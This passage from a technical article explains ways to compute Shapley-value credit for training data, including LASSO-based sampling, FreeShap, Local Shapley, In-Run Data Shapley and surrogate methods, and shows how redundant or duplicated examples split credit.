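*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of trainings much further by assuming that only a few examples matter. To form each coalition, the method picks an inclusion probability p at random, then includes each example with probability p. It trains a model on each of many such coalitions and fits a regression that predicts a model's utility from the examples in its training set. After rescaling, each example's coefficient estimates its average marginal effect, which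 is the average change in utility from including it.

Ordinary regression would need at least as many trained models as examples. Lin and colleagues instead used LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. If only k of the n examples have an effect, LASSO needs a number of models proportional to k log n. Jia and colleagues had also assumed that few examples have large values, but their method still needed a number of trainings roughly proportional to n.

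In one experiment, Lin and colleagues added a small red square to 50 of 50,000 training images, so that the trained model misclassified any test image with the same square. They then tried to identify the training images that caused these mistakes. They trained 16 × k × log₂ n models, which is about 12,500 for k = 50 and n = 50,000. Permutation sampling would have needed 50,000 trainings for a single ordering. At the reported 108.5 seconds per training, 12,500 models would take about 16 days on one machine. On average, 96.9% of the images their method flagged were altered ones, and it found 54.4% of the 50 altered images.

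Researchers can also reuse the same models to explain any number of behaviours, because the coalitions don't depend on the behaviour being explained. Explaining another mistake only requires scoring the existing models on it. In one experiment, researchers grouped 1.2 million ImageNet images by web address into 5,025 players and prepared 739 models. Scoring all the models on 40 test images took about 22 minutes.

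To save time, the researchers started from the ImageNet model trained on all the data and briefly trained it further on each coalition, instead of training each model from scratch. Such a model may keep traces of examples outside the coalition, so its score only roughly approximates the coalition's utility. In an experiment with 20 altered images, this shortcut found only 0.8% of them, while the same number of models trained from scratch found 58.8%. With six times as many models, the shortcut found 64.8%.

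Lin and colleagues knew k in these experiments because they had altered the images themselves, but k is unknown for ordinary predictions. They assumed k = 20 when explaining predictions on a set of about 10,000 ImageNet images, which led them to train roughly 2,700 models. If thousands of documents each contribute a little to an answer, the assumption fails and the method no longer reduces the number of retrainings.

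The large experiments also didn't estimate Shapley values. The average marginal effect equals the Shapley value when p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, because every coalition size then has the same chance. Lin and colleagues mostly chose p from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which almost entirely excludes very small and very large coalitions. The result is a semivalue, whose credits don't add up to the total. They tested a version that approximates the Shapley value, but only on simulated data and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. This version did well with few trainings, but a competing regression method was slightly more accurate on the digits with more than about 50 trainings per example.

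### When two runs on the same data differ

For a neural network, a coalition's utility also depends on the random seed, so it is not the single fixed number we have treated it as so far. The seed determines things like the starting parameters and the order in which the model reads the data. If we define the utility as the average over seeds, each training run gives only a noisy measurement of it.

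Suppose adding an example raises average accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, while accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An effect this small is realistic, since the patients in Ghorbani and Zou's breast cancer experiment had an average value of less than 0.02 points. If we measure the effect by independently training one model with the example and one without, the difference in their accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71 points, which is 71 times the effect.

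Averaging over 5,000 pairs reduces the standard error to 0.01 points, which is still as large as the effect. It takes 20,000 pairs, or 40,000 trainings, to measure one example's marginal contribution to one coalition with a standard error half the size of the effect.

Permutation sampling doesn't need to measure every contribution this precisely, because averaging over orders also averages out the seed noise. But measuring a Shapley value of 0.01 points would still take about 20,000 orders, even if the example's true contribution were the same in every order. With 1,000 examples, that is 20 million trainings.

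Using the same seed for every run makes the utilities repeatable, but it doesn't solve the problem because the values then describe only that seed. Adding an example can also change which examples are batched together in each later training step, so two runs with the same seed may still differ for reasons that have little to do with the example's content.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) measured how much this noise can affect a ranking. Across estimates repeated with new training runs, the average rank correlation for Shapley values was only about 0.038, so the rankings were almost unrelated. For the Banzhaf value, a semivalue that gives every coalition equal weight, it was about 0.856. A Shapley ranking from a limited number of noisy runs may therefore give very little information about the true Shapley values, although the low correlation doesn't mean those values are undefined.

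Seed noise matters less when the players are large. Removing a whole domain from a language model's training data can change its performance much more than changing the seed does, whereas removing a single page usually has a tiny effect. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* points out that credit averaged over seeds describes what the learning algorithm does on average, not the particular model that someone has trained and released.

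### How far has retraining gone?

Researchers continue to improve sampling. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* lists many refinements, such as sampling coalitions of each size separately and taking more samples where contributions vary most. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) reports one of the largest recent gains.

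One method first measures the utility of some random coalitions and fits a simpler function, such as a set of decision trees, to the results. The Shapley values of this function are quick to calculate exactly. The method then corrects these values using the differences between the real utilities and the function's predictions. A better fit makes the correction smaller and reduces the sampling error it adds.

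Across eight datasets, the error was up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling and up to 3.4 times lower than with the best earlier method. But the plotted tests are from feature attribution, where evaluating a coalition means running an existing model on an altered input. They used 10 to 640 evaluations per player. In data attribution, each evaluation requires training a model, so even 10 per player would mean 10,000 trainings for 1,000 training examples. The tree-based version also does worse than older methods when there are few evaluations. Random differences between training runs would further limit the gain in data attribution, because they can't be predicted from the coalition.

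The other way to reduce the computation is to use fewer players or models that take less compute to train. Ghorbani and Zou were able to value 60,000 hospital records by dividing the patients into 146 groups, so each order needed at most 146 trainings. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes using 64 random orders to divide payment among whole data sources. Its method trains a proxy, a model that stands in for the real one, and stores each coalition's utility in case the same coalition comes up again.

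For the 16 domains of the Pile, 64 orders would involve at most 865 of the 65,536 possible coalitions. Training GPT-2-small on each would still take about 3,460 GPU-days, or nine and a half years on one A100. A smaller proxy model would train faster, but the credit would then describe how the proxy learns, and the same data might affect the larger model differently.

Retraining-based Shapley values therefore seem to have been limited to small models or small numbers of players. Ghorbani and Zou valued 3,000 individual emails with a naive Bayes classifier, which trains very quickly, and 5,000 veterinary notes with a neural network, retraining only its last layer. Wang and colleagues retrained a language model, but with only five sources as players, which makes 32 coalitions. Lin and colleagues used as many as 307,159 players, each an Amazon user who had reviewed books, but they estimated the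 average marginal effect instead of the Shapley value.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) includes experiments on fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. To the researchers' knowledge, this matches the largest scale in any work on making Data Shapley more efficient. They used truncated sampling for the smaller models and FreeShap for the language models. FreeShap is an approximation that avoids fine-tuning a new model for each coalition.

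## Can Shapley credit be computed without retraining?

FreeShap replaces fine-tuning with something that takes less compute, and every method that avoids retraining makes a similar substitution. Shapley values are defined for a game, which consists of a list of players and a utility for every coalition of them. In the original game, the utilities come from retraining. A method that gets its utilities another way can compute correct Shapley values, but for a different game.

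### Stand-in models

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item by finding the K training examples most similar to it and taking a vote among their labels. It has no parameters to adjust, so "training" it on a coalition means ignoring the examples outside the coalition. In a second 2019 paper, *Efficient task-specific data valuation for nearest neighbor algorithms*, Jia and colleagues found a fast, exact way to calculate Shapley values for this kind of classifier.

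Take one test item and let the utility be the number of votes for the correct label divided by K. Number the n training examples from the nearest to the test item (1) to the furthest (n), and let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. As long as n is at least K, the Shapley values are

φₙ = cₙ / n

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + [(cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁) / K] × [min(K, i) / i]

The calculation starts with the furthest example and works inwards. The furthest example gets a vote only if it is among the first K to join, which happens in K/n of the orders. Its vote is worth 1/K, so its credit is 1/n if its label is correct. The second line compares two adjacent examples in the ranking. Swapping one for the other changes the vote only if fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer examples are present, which has probability min(K, i)/i.

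Suppose the test item is a photograph of a cat, K is 1, and there are four training photographs.

| Distance from the test photograph | Label | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | cat | 5/6 |
| 2 | dog | −1/6 |
| 3 | cat | 1/3 |
| 4 (furthest) | dog | 0 |

The nearest photograph determines the answer when all four are present. The third-nearest still gets a value of 1/3, because it would supply the right answer if the two nearer ones were missing. The values add up to 1, as the efficiency axiom requires.

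Apart from measuring the distances, most of the computation is sorting the examples, so the time grows roughly as n log n instead of 2ⁿ. A training example's value for a whole test set is the sum of its values for the individual test items.

For someone who uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, this method gives the exact Shapley values for their model. People also apply it to neural networks, by measuring distances between the network's internal representations of the examples. The values then describe a nearest-neighbour classifier built on those representations rather than the network people use. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* objects that it is unclear how closely such a substitute resembles the original learning algorithm, or how to interpret the scores.

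For language models the resemblance can be poor. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, calculated nearest-neighbour Shapley values for HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot responses that people had rated for helpfulness. They compared the values of 1,960 responses with how much each one helped a language model when it appeared in the prompt as an example. The correlation was 0.0003. The comparison involved no retraining, so it doesn't measure how far the values are from those of the original game. The values carried so little information because the nearest-neighbour utility rewarded a response for having the same kind of rating as similar responses, which can be true of a response full of errors.

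FreeShap stays closer to the original model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, designed it for language models that someone has already trained on general text and wants to fine-tune for a task such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only a short distance. Over a short distance, a model's output changes almost linearly with its parameters, and for a linear model there is a formula for the result of training:

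f_S(x) = K(x, S) × K(S, S)⁻¹ × Y_S

Here f_S(x) is the prediction for a test item x after training on coalition S, and Y_S contains the labels of the examples in S. K(x, S) lists how similar x is to each example in S, and K(S, S) lists how similar those examples are to each other. Two items are similar if changing the parameters would affect the model's outputs on both in the same way. This similarity measure is called the neural tangent kernel, and predicting with the formula is a form of kernel regression.

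The similarities depend only on the original model, so FreeShap calculates them once for all pairs. To find the utility of a coalition, it picks out the relevant rows and columns, applies the formula and measures accuracy on the test items. It still samples random orders, but a matrix calculation replaces each training run.

The players and coalitions are those of the original game, and only the utilities differ. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast-DataShapley* that if the substitute utility is within ε of the true one for every coalition, each Shapley value is within 2ε of its true value. Utilities that are accurate to one percentage point therefore guarantee each value only to within 0.02, which is at least 20 times the average value in a training set of 1,000 examples. The actual errors may be far smaller, since errors in different coalitions can cancel out, but a close match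 in accuracy is not enough to show that the credit is also close.

Sun and colleagues also timed FreeShap on small image classifiers trained on 100 images. It took 1,628 seconds on handwritten digits and 3,173 seconds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Sampled Data Shapley with retraining took 15,731 and 33,228 seconds, about ten times as long.

The FreeShap paper gives a further reason to prefer Shapley values to leave-one-out effects. If an example is helpful on average, a reliable method should rarely give it a negative score when all the other training data is replaced with a fresh sample from the same source. Wang, Lin and colleagues show that the probability of a negative score is at most the variance of the score divided by the square of its average. Under two assumptions, this limit is no higher for the Shapley value than for leave-one-out. The assumptions are that an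 example's average effect shrinks as the coalition grows, and that its effect varies at least as much on the largest coalitions as on coalitions of a typical size. A lower limit doesn't guarantee fewer sign changes, but the paper reports fewer sign changes for Shapley values in its experiments.

### Training on fewer coalitions

*Local Shapley* keeps the retraining and reduces the number of players. Many models use only a small part of the training data for any one prediction. A decision tree, for example, sorts items into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, and its answer for a new item depends mostly on the training examples in the same group. For each test item, the method selects a support set of training examples that could matter and assumes that all the others contribute nothing. If N is the support set, the utility of a coalition S becomes

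v_local(S) = v(S ∩ N)

With ten examples in the support set, there are 1,024 coalitions to train on, however large the full training set is.

The error depends on how much the excluded examples interact with those in the support. If an excluded example can change a support member's marginal contribution by at most ℓ, ignoring it shifts that member's Shapley value by at most ℓ/2, because the excluded example comes before the member in only half of the orders. The total error in the member's value is at most half the sum of the ℓ values for all excluded examples.

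Examples that serve only as backups can easily be left out of the support set by mistake. In the cat example, a support set of the two nearest photographs gives the first a value of 1 and the second 0. The third photograph loses its share of 1/3 because the method chooses the support set using a model trained on all the data, and this photograph matters only when the others are absent. When several examples could each have produced a behaviour, a support set that is too small gives all the credit to only some of them.

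Test items with overlapping support sets share some coalitions, so the method trains one model for each distinct coalition and reuses it for every test item whose support set contains that coalition. No exact algorithm can skip any of these coalitions, for the reason given in the previous section, so none could train fewer models for the same support sets.

When the support sets are too large for this, the method samples coalitions from them. *Local Shapley* reports that, for a nearest-neighbour classifier of handwritten digits, the sampled version needed 0.9 million trainings before its estimates stabilised, compared with 1,126 million for ordinary sampling. The correlation between the resulting values and those of the full game was 0.84 with 10 neighbours in each support set and 0.90 with 20.

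The results were weaker for a graph neural network, a model that classifies items using the links between them, such as citations between papers. The number of trainings fell from 28.2 million to 1.7 million, which is still far too many for a large model, and the correlation with the full game was only 0.52. The support sets also have to match the way the model works. Choosing them with a decision tree instead of following the links gave a correlation of 0.14, slightly below the 0.16 from choosing examples at random.

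A language model has no obvious support set. *Local Shapley* suggests that a deep network's internal representations could identify the nearest training examples, but warns that in densely connected models the excluded examples may have too much influence for the approximation to work.

### Valuing the steps of a single run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* proposes In-Run Data Shapley, which calculates credit during a single training run but does not use the original game.

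A neural network learns through many small updates. At each step, the learning algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss on each one, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. In-Run Data Shapley treats each step as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch.

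Let w be the parameters just before the step, η the learning rate (which sets the size of the step), and g_z the gradient for training example z. If only the examples in a coalition S took part, the parameters would move to

w(S) = w − η × the sum of g_z over all z in S

The behaviour of interest is the loss on some query q, such as the loss on the answer "Canada" to the cheese question. The utility of S is how far this one step lowers that loss:

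u(S) = loss on q at w − loss on q at w(S)

The paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would give helpful examples negative values. But its experiments treat examples with negative values as harmful, so the sign used here fits the results better.

A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 coalitions, so trying all of them at every step would still be slow. In-Run Data Shapley instead uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line or a simple curve. Since each step is small, the straight line is already fairly accurate:

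u(S) ≈ η × the sum of g_q · g_z over all z in S

Here g_q is the gradient of the loss on the query, and the dot product g_q · g_z is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that learning from z also lowers the loss on q. In this approximation, each example adds a fixed amount whatever else is in the batch, and that amount is its Shapley value:

first-order credit of z = η × g_q · g_z

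The curve adds a second term. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss, which describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. Then

second-order credit of z = η × g_q · g_z − (η²/2) × g_zᵀ H G

where G is the sum of the gradients of all the examples in the batch, including z. If two examples push the parameters in the same direction, the loss usually falls by less than the sum of their separate effects, because the curve flattens out. This joint effect belongs to neither example alone, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Each example's share of all its joint effects then comes to a single product with G, and there is no need to go through the coalitions.

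An example's credit for the whole run is the sum of its credits from the steps it took part in. Because Shapley values are additive, this sum is also a Shapley value, for a game whose utility is the sum of the steps' utilities. If the calculation at each step is exact, all the examples' credits add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

The paper describes the summed utility as the change in loss over the run if training had used only the coalition, but this is right only for a single step. Each step starts from the parameters that the real run had reached, which were shaped by all the earlier data, including examples outside the coalition. The utility of a coalition that leaves some data out is therefore not the performance of any model that someone could train.

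The difference from the original game is easier to see when each batch contains one example and the model trains on each example once. In-Run Data Shapley then credits each example with the fall in loss when the model trains on it, as Gradient Shapley does for one random order. Gradient Shapley then averages over many orders, whereas In-Run Data Shapley uses only the order that occurred. With larger batches, In-Run Data Shapley also averages over the orders within each batch.

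This is an advantage for some purposes, because the values describe the particular model the run produced and seed noise doesn't affect them. But another run on the same data in a different order would give different values.

*Local Shapley* found that its own method approximated the graph neural network's retraining-based values better than In-Run Data Shapley did. This is not surprising, given how different the In-Run game is from the retraining game.

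### How one backward pass is enough

Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards through the network from the loss. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, so it can process the batch in one pass. The credit formula needs a dot product for each example, and the obvious way to get it is to compute each example's gradient separately. That takes one pass per example, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters.

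In-Run Data Shapley avoids this with a shortcut that works layer by layer. In a simple layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of two much shorter lists: the layer's inputs, a, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, b. (An outer product multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other.) For a query q and an example z, the dot product of the two gradients is therefore

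(a_q · a_z) × (b_q · b_z)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a dot product between two lists of a million numbers with two dot products between lists of 1,000. Backpropagation already computes a and b. The method adds the query to the batch and gets the dot product for every example from a single pass. It leaves the query out of the parameter update so the model doesn't learn from it. The formula is slightly longer for text, because each document has many positions.

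Computing second-order credit requires one more pass. On GPT-2-small, training took almost the same time with first-order credit as without it, and about twice as long with second-order credit. Both methods were more than 30 times faster than computing each gradient separately.

### The GPT-2-small study

The researchers tested the method on a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. They first checked the Taylor approximation by taking random coalitions from a batch and comparing the approximate fall in loss with the actual one. The typical error was under 10% for the first-order version and under 4% for the second-order version. With a higher learning rate, the errors were under 5% and 2%. A larger step should make the approximation worse. The researchers attribute the opposite result to how they measure error, because a small step changes the loss so little that even a tiny numerical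 error looks large by comparison.

These figures are averages that exclude 20% of the measurements as outliers, and they describe the utility of coalitions in single steps. They don't show how errors in an example's credit build up over a whole run.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but the researchers trained GPT-2-small with AdamW, a version of the widely used Adam optimiser. Adam rescales each parameter's update using the gradients from earlier steps, so an example's effect doesn't depend only on its own gradient. The method has no exact shortcut for Adam and uses plain gradient descent as an approximation. The credits therefore describe steps that differ from the ones the model took, and they may not add up to the actual fall in loss. The researchers argue that the approximation works well in practice.

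To test the scores, the researchers trained the model for 20,000 steps on part of the Pile and valued each training text by its effect on the loss on separate validation texts. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. A new model trained without the texts with negative values needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75. Removing texts according to influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out effects from the final model, also helped, but slightly less.

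Some of the texts with the lowest values were plainly useless, such as strings of meaningless numbers or symbols, and many of the negative texts from PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, consisted of blank space. Others looked normal, but the paper suggests that they differed too much from the validation texts, which would make them unhelpful for that test without making them bad. The first-order and second-order versions improved training by about the same amount, so the experiment supports the general approach more than the addition of the second-order term.

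In another experiment, researchers tried to find the training text behind a piece of writing. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite training texts with increasing freedom, used each rewritten version as a query, and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. The original ranked first for close paraphrases and 32nd on average for heavily reworded versions. For new pieces on a loosely related topic, such as a story about a violinist instead of an article about a band, its average rank was 142 with second-order credit and 146 with first-order credit. It was 292 with influence functions and about 20,900 with BM25, a standard measure of overlap in wording.

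The paper concludes that authors should receive compensation even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks are good evidence that the method detects more than copied wording. But they come from only three groups of texts, and a high rank doesn't show how large a share of the credit the original received. No one removed the original and retrained the model to see whether it became worse at producing the related piece.

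In-Run Data Shapley calculates credit during training, so it needs the query in advance. This works for a fixed benchmark, but not for the most common situation, in which someone notices a strange answer after the model's release. The paper's suggested solution is to save copies of the model during training and estimate the credit from those. TracIn, an older method, already works this way, and its ideal version, which uses every training step, gives exactly the first-order credit.

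### What happens to copies

The two versions of In-Run Data Shapley treat identical documents in a batch differently. First-order credit depends only on a document's own gradient and the query's, so adding a second copy to the batch doesn't reduce the credit of the first. The paper points out that the second-order term does reduce it, because the copies' joint effect is large and the Shapley value divides it between them. (This assumes that the loss curves upwards in the direction of the step, as it usually does when further learning brings smaller gains.)

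The paper doesn't calculate this discount over a whole run, but a model with a single parameter gives an idea of its size. Let the parameter w start at 0, and let the document and the query each have the loss ½(w − 1)². This loss starts at 0.5 and reaches 0 at w = 1, when the model has fully learned the document's claim. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the same batch at every step, the credits are as follows.

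| | One copy in the batch | Two copies in the batch, each |
|---|---|---|
| First-order credit, first step | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Second-order credit, first step | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| First-order credit, whole run | 0.526 | 0.278 |
| Second-order credit, whole run | 0.500 | 0.250 |

In the first step, the second-order discount is only about 5%, because the model still has most of the document left to learn after one small step. Over the whole run, even the first-order credit falls by almost half. With two copies, the model learns twice as fast, so the gradients shrink sooner and each copy gets less credit in every later step. Most of the discount therefore comes from the falling loss, and very little from the interaction term.

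Retraining would also give each copy 0.25, matching the second-order total, because either copy alone would eventually bring the loss to zero. So when copies always appear together, In-Run Data Shapley can give them the same fractional credit as the original game, and the fraction is no more informative about whether one copy was enough.

Language models usually train on most of their texts only once or a few times, and copies of a text rarely appear in the same batch. If 320,000 texts go into batches of 16 at random, a text has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of sharing a batch with its only copy. The interaction term covers only the current batch, so it will almost never apply to such a pair.

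The credit then depends on which copy comes first. If the one-parameter model trains on one copy in its first step and the other in its second, their second-order credits are 0.095 and 0.077, although the documents are identical. If the model had many steps to learn from the first copy before training on the second, the second would get almost no credit. This doesn't break the symmetry requirement, because the two copies make different contributions to this game. But someone looking for the source of the claim could easily conclude that the later copy was irrelevant, even though the model would have learned the same thing from it if the earlier one had been missing.

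The study of GPT-2-small found a similar pattern on a larger scale. As training went on, the average credit of texts from every domain shrank towards zero. For a query about mathematics, the value of general web pages was positive for the first few steps, then negative, and eventually near zero. The paper attributes this to general text teaching the basics of language, which the model needs to learn only once. According to the paper, retraining-based values can't capture this sensitivity to timing. The sensitivity is useful for studying how a model learns but hard to defend as a basis for payment, since authors have no control over when a model is trained on their work.

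### Predicting the credit

Another approach is to train a second model to predict Shapley values. It relies on the fact that Shapley values also solve a regression problem. The regression assigns each training example a number and predicts a coalition's utility as the sum of its members' numbers. If coalitions are weighted correctly by size and the numbers are constrained to add up to the total that efficiency requires, the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values.

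Sun and colleagues use this to train a neural network that takes a test image and a label and outputs a value for every training image. The network learns by predicting the utilities of random coalitions, so its training doesn't require the correct Shapley values. Once trained, it can value the training images for a new test image immediately.

The method, Fast-DataShapley, solves the original game approximately, but it still requires retraining because it learns from the utilities of models trained on many coalitions. For 100 training images, this preparation took 2,353 seconds on handwritten digits and 4,324 seconds on CIFAR-10, longer than FreeShap needed. Fast-DataShapley's advantage comes when there are many queries. A faster variant, which combines the images into ten groups and gives all the images in a group the same value, took 183 seconds on the digits and 259 seconds on CIFAR-10.

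Sun and colleagues tested the values by removing the highest-valued images, retraining, and measuring the loss on the test image. A higher loss means the method found images that mattered more. After they removed 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, the loss was 4.5 for Fast-DataShapley and 2.2 for FreeShap.

This comparison favours Fast-DataShapley, because the researchers calculated the other methods' values for accuracy on the whole test set rather than for the individual image. The test is also quite easy to pass, because with 100 images in ten equal classes, the most damaging 10% to remove are probably the ten that share the test image's label. The variant that gives every image in a group the same value scored even higher, at 6.9.

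*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining image generators by sampling from the finished model. The players are contributors, such as artists, whose names appear in the descriptions of their images. To find the utility of a coalition containing Van Gogh and Cézanne, the method prompts the model with only those artists' descriptions, in the same proportions as in the training data, and scores the resulting pictures for a quality such as aesthetic appeal or variety. To reduce the amount of sampling, it fits a set of decision trees to the scores of some coalitions and calculates the trees' exact Shapley values. Witter and colleagues use a similar technique but correct for the trees' errors, whereas SurrogateSHAP uses the trees' values directly.

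The new game matches the original one only if a model trained on Van Gogh and Cézanne alone would produce the same pictures for their descriptions as the full model does. Lu and colleagues prove that the error in a coalition's utility is small if the pictures would be nearly the same. But if Cézanne's paintings also improved the model's imitations of Van Gogh, the new game would give Cézanne no credit for that, as the original would, because the finished model produces the same Van Gogh pictures whether or not Cézanne is in the coalition. The method therefore measures what the model can do with each artist's name more than what it learned from each artist's work. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report that it predicted the behaviour of other trained models better than earlier methods did, in tests that included the image generators Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1.

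Song and colleagues avoid training altogether by placing training examples in a language model's prompt and measuring how they change the probability of a response. The players are the 15 examples most similar to a target, a coalition is the set of examples in the prompt, and the utility is the log-probability of the target's response. Learning from a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so an example that helps in a prompt may not help in training.

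Even this game has 32,768 coalitions per target. Song and colleagues simplify it by trying each example alone and recording how much it changes the log-probability from that with an empty prompt. This takes 16 model runs per target, compared with 301 for an estimate based on 20 random orders. Over 200 targets, the average rank correlation between the simplified scores and the random-order estimates was 0.66.

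The paper calls this close to the limit set by sampling noise, because two estimates from ten orders each had a correlation of only 0.73. But an estimate from all 20 orders is more reliable than either half. By the usual formula for test reliability, an error-free score would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the 20-order estimate, so the simplification does lose some information.

The method is fast enough for large datasets. It scored 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses in 9.7 hours of GPU time, and Song and colleagues estimate that retraining-based Data Shapley would need at least 2,600 hours. On HelpSteer2, they used the scores to flag top-rated responses that made the model worse at predicting other top-rated responses. They paired these with similar low-rated responses and used another language model to check whether the ratings contradicted each other. It found contradictions in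 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 pairs chosen at random from the unflagged responses.

The 160,800 pairs are a dataset for preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the response that people preferred. Song and colleagues flagged suspicious pairs, corrected or removed them, and trained the model again. The retrained model chose the right response in 0.5–0.6% more of the test pairs. This small improvement is only indirect evidence for the credit scores. To find mislabelled pairs, the researchers relied mainly on the effect of similar pairs on the model's confidence in a pair's label, because a pair's own effect on others was not enough to show that it was mislabelled.

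Trying each example alone also fails to account for redundancy. If two of the 15 examples are identical, each gets credit for the full effect it has by itself. Such a score can show that one example would be enough, at least in a prompt, which a Shapley value can't do. But the scores no longer add up to the effect of all the examples together, and ten copies of the same claim would together receive ten times the credit of one.

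## How much credit does an example get when others would have sufficed?

Under the efficiency axiom, ten copies of an example cannot together receive ten times the credit that one would receive alone, so the Shapley value divides the credit among them. Suppose m of the n training examples make the same false claim, any one of them would teach it to the model, and no other example affects whether the model learns it. A coalition then has a utility of 1 if it contains at least one of the m examples and 0 otherwise. This is the simplest case of overdetermination, in which separate sets of examples would each have been enough to produce the behaviour.

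When the examples join in a random order, the utility rises from 0 to 1 when the first of the m arrives, and the others add nothing. Each of the m is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/m. If m is at least 2, each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, like the two identical documents discussed earlier. The number of unrelated examples affects neither result.

An example's effect alone, also shown in the table, is its marginal contribution to the empty coalition.

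| Examples that would each suffice (m) | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out effect of each | Effect of each alone | Effect of removing all m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As in the three-document game, each example adds all of the utility in some orders and none of it in the rest, never a fraction such as 0.1 or 0.001. Bai and Zhi observed a similar split in an artificial dataset, where an example's contribution to random coalitions was large in 40% of cases and close to zero in 57%.

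In the general formula for Bai and Zhi's model of interchangeable points, each point in a group of m has a Shapley value of ρ/m, where ρ is the value lost when the group is unrepresented. Real examples are seldom perfectly interchangeable, so Bai and Zhi also tried a version with random variation within each group. A point added 0.117 when no other point from its group was present and 0.004 when the group already had a representative. The second point therefore added about 3% as much as the first, so the shares would be close to ρ/m but not exactly equal.

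Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, prove a related result that holds even when no single example is enough. They copy an entire training set and train on the original and the copy together. Their learning algorithm minimises the average loss, which doesn't change when every example is doubled, so it produces the same model. Symmetry then splits the total credit equally between the originals and the copies. An individual example's credit need not fall by exactly half, because a coalition with two copies of one example and one of another may produce a different model from a coalition with one of each.

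### A minor example can outrank a thousand important ones

Suppose 1,000 web pages say that caciocavallo comes from Canada, and any one of them is enough to raise the probability of that answer by 0.8. Another page, about Canadian dairy farms, raises it by 0.01 whatever else is in the training set.

| | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 1,000 pages | 0.0008 | 0 |
| The dairy page | 0.01 | 0.01 |

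The dairy page gets 12.5 times as much credit as any one of the 1,000 pages that make the false claim, so it comes first in a ranking by Shapley value. Yet removing it would lower the probability by only 0.01, while removing all 1,000 would lower it by 0.8. Their shares add up to 0.8, but a list of separate scores doesn't show which pages belong together.

In general, each of m interchangeable examples gets more credit than a unique example only if the group's effect is more than m times as large. Bai and Zhi discuss a dataset with nine unique points and a group of 91 interchangeable ones. If the group matters as much as each unique point, a unique point gets 91 times as much credit as a member of the group. Favouring unusual points can help someone choose a varied training set, but it misleads someone who wants to know where a widespread claim came from.

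Copies can also reduce the credit of another example that only partly overlaps with them. Suppose document B raises the utility by 0.6 on its own, but by only 0.2 once document A is present. With these two documents, B joins first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.4. If we add a copy of A that contributes nothing beyond A itself, B comes before both copies in only a third of the orders, and its value falls to 0.33. With 1,000 copies of A, its value would be close to its leave-one-out effect of 0.2.

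*What makes you unique?* (2021) derives the same weights in a different setting, using Shapley values to measure how much each variable in a dataset helps to identify a person. If the dataset lists both an email address and a phone number, the two may be nearly equivalent. Adding an exact duplicate of a variable lowers the original's value, but not to zero.

### The same share when every example is necessary

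Now suppose the model makes the claim only after training on all m examples. For instance, ten documents might each supply one step in a chain of reasoning, as B and C did in the three-document game. The credit now goes to whichever of the m examples joins last. Each is equally likely to be last, so each again has a Shapley value of 1/m. The proof of the standard theorem uses this utility as a building block.

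The share is also 1/m if any k of the m examples are enough. In a random ordering, the credit goes to the kth of the m examples to arrive, and each has a 1/m chance of being kth. Symmetry and efficiency imply the same share, because the examples are interchangeable.

With ten examples, the measurements look like this:

| What the model needs | Shapley value of each | Effect of each alone | Leave-one-out effect of each |
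|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of the 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any 2 of the 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any 9 of the 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Ten shares of 0.1 don't show whether removing a claim from the model requires deleting one document or all ten. Deleting one is enough if the model learns the claim only when all ten are present, but deleting nine has no effect if any one of them is sufficient.

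Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, proves a two-player version to argue that "Shapley value cannot detect redundancy". The players are two models with identical outputs, and the utility is 1 if at least one of them is present. With two players, the Shapley value is the average of a player's effect alone and its leave-one-out effect, so each model gets

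½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

You's own measure of uniqueness compares a model's outputs with the closest weighted mixture of the other models' outputs. This measure is zero for both models because each can replace the other exactly.

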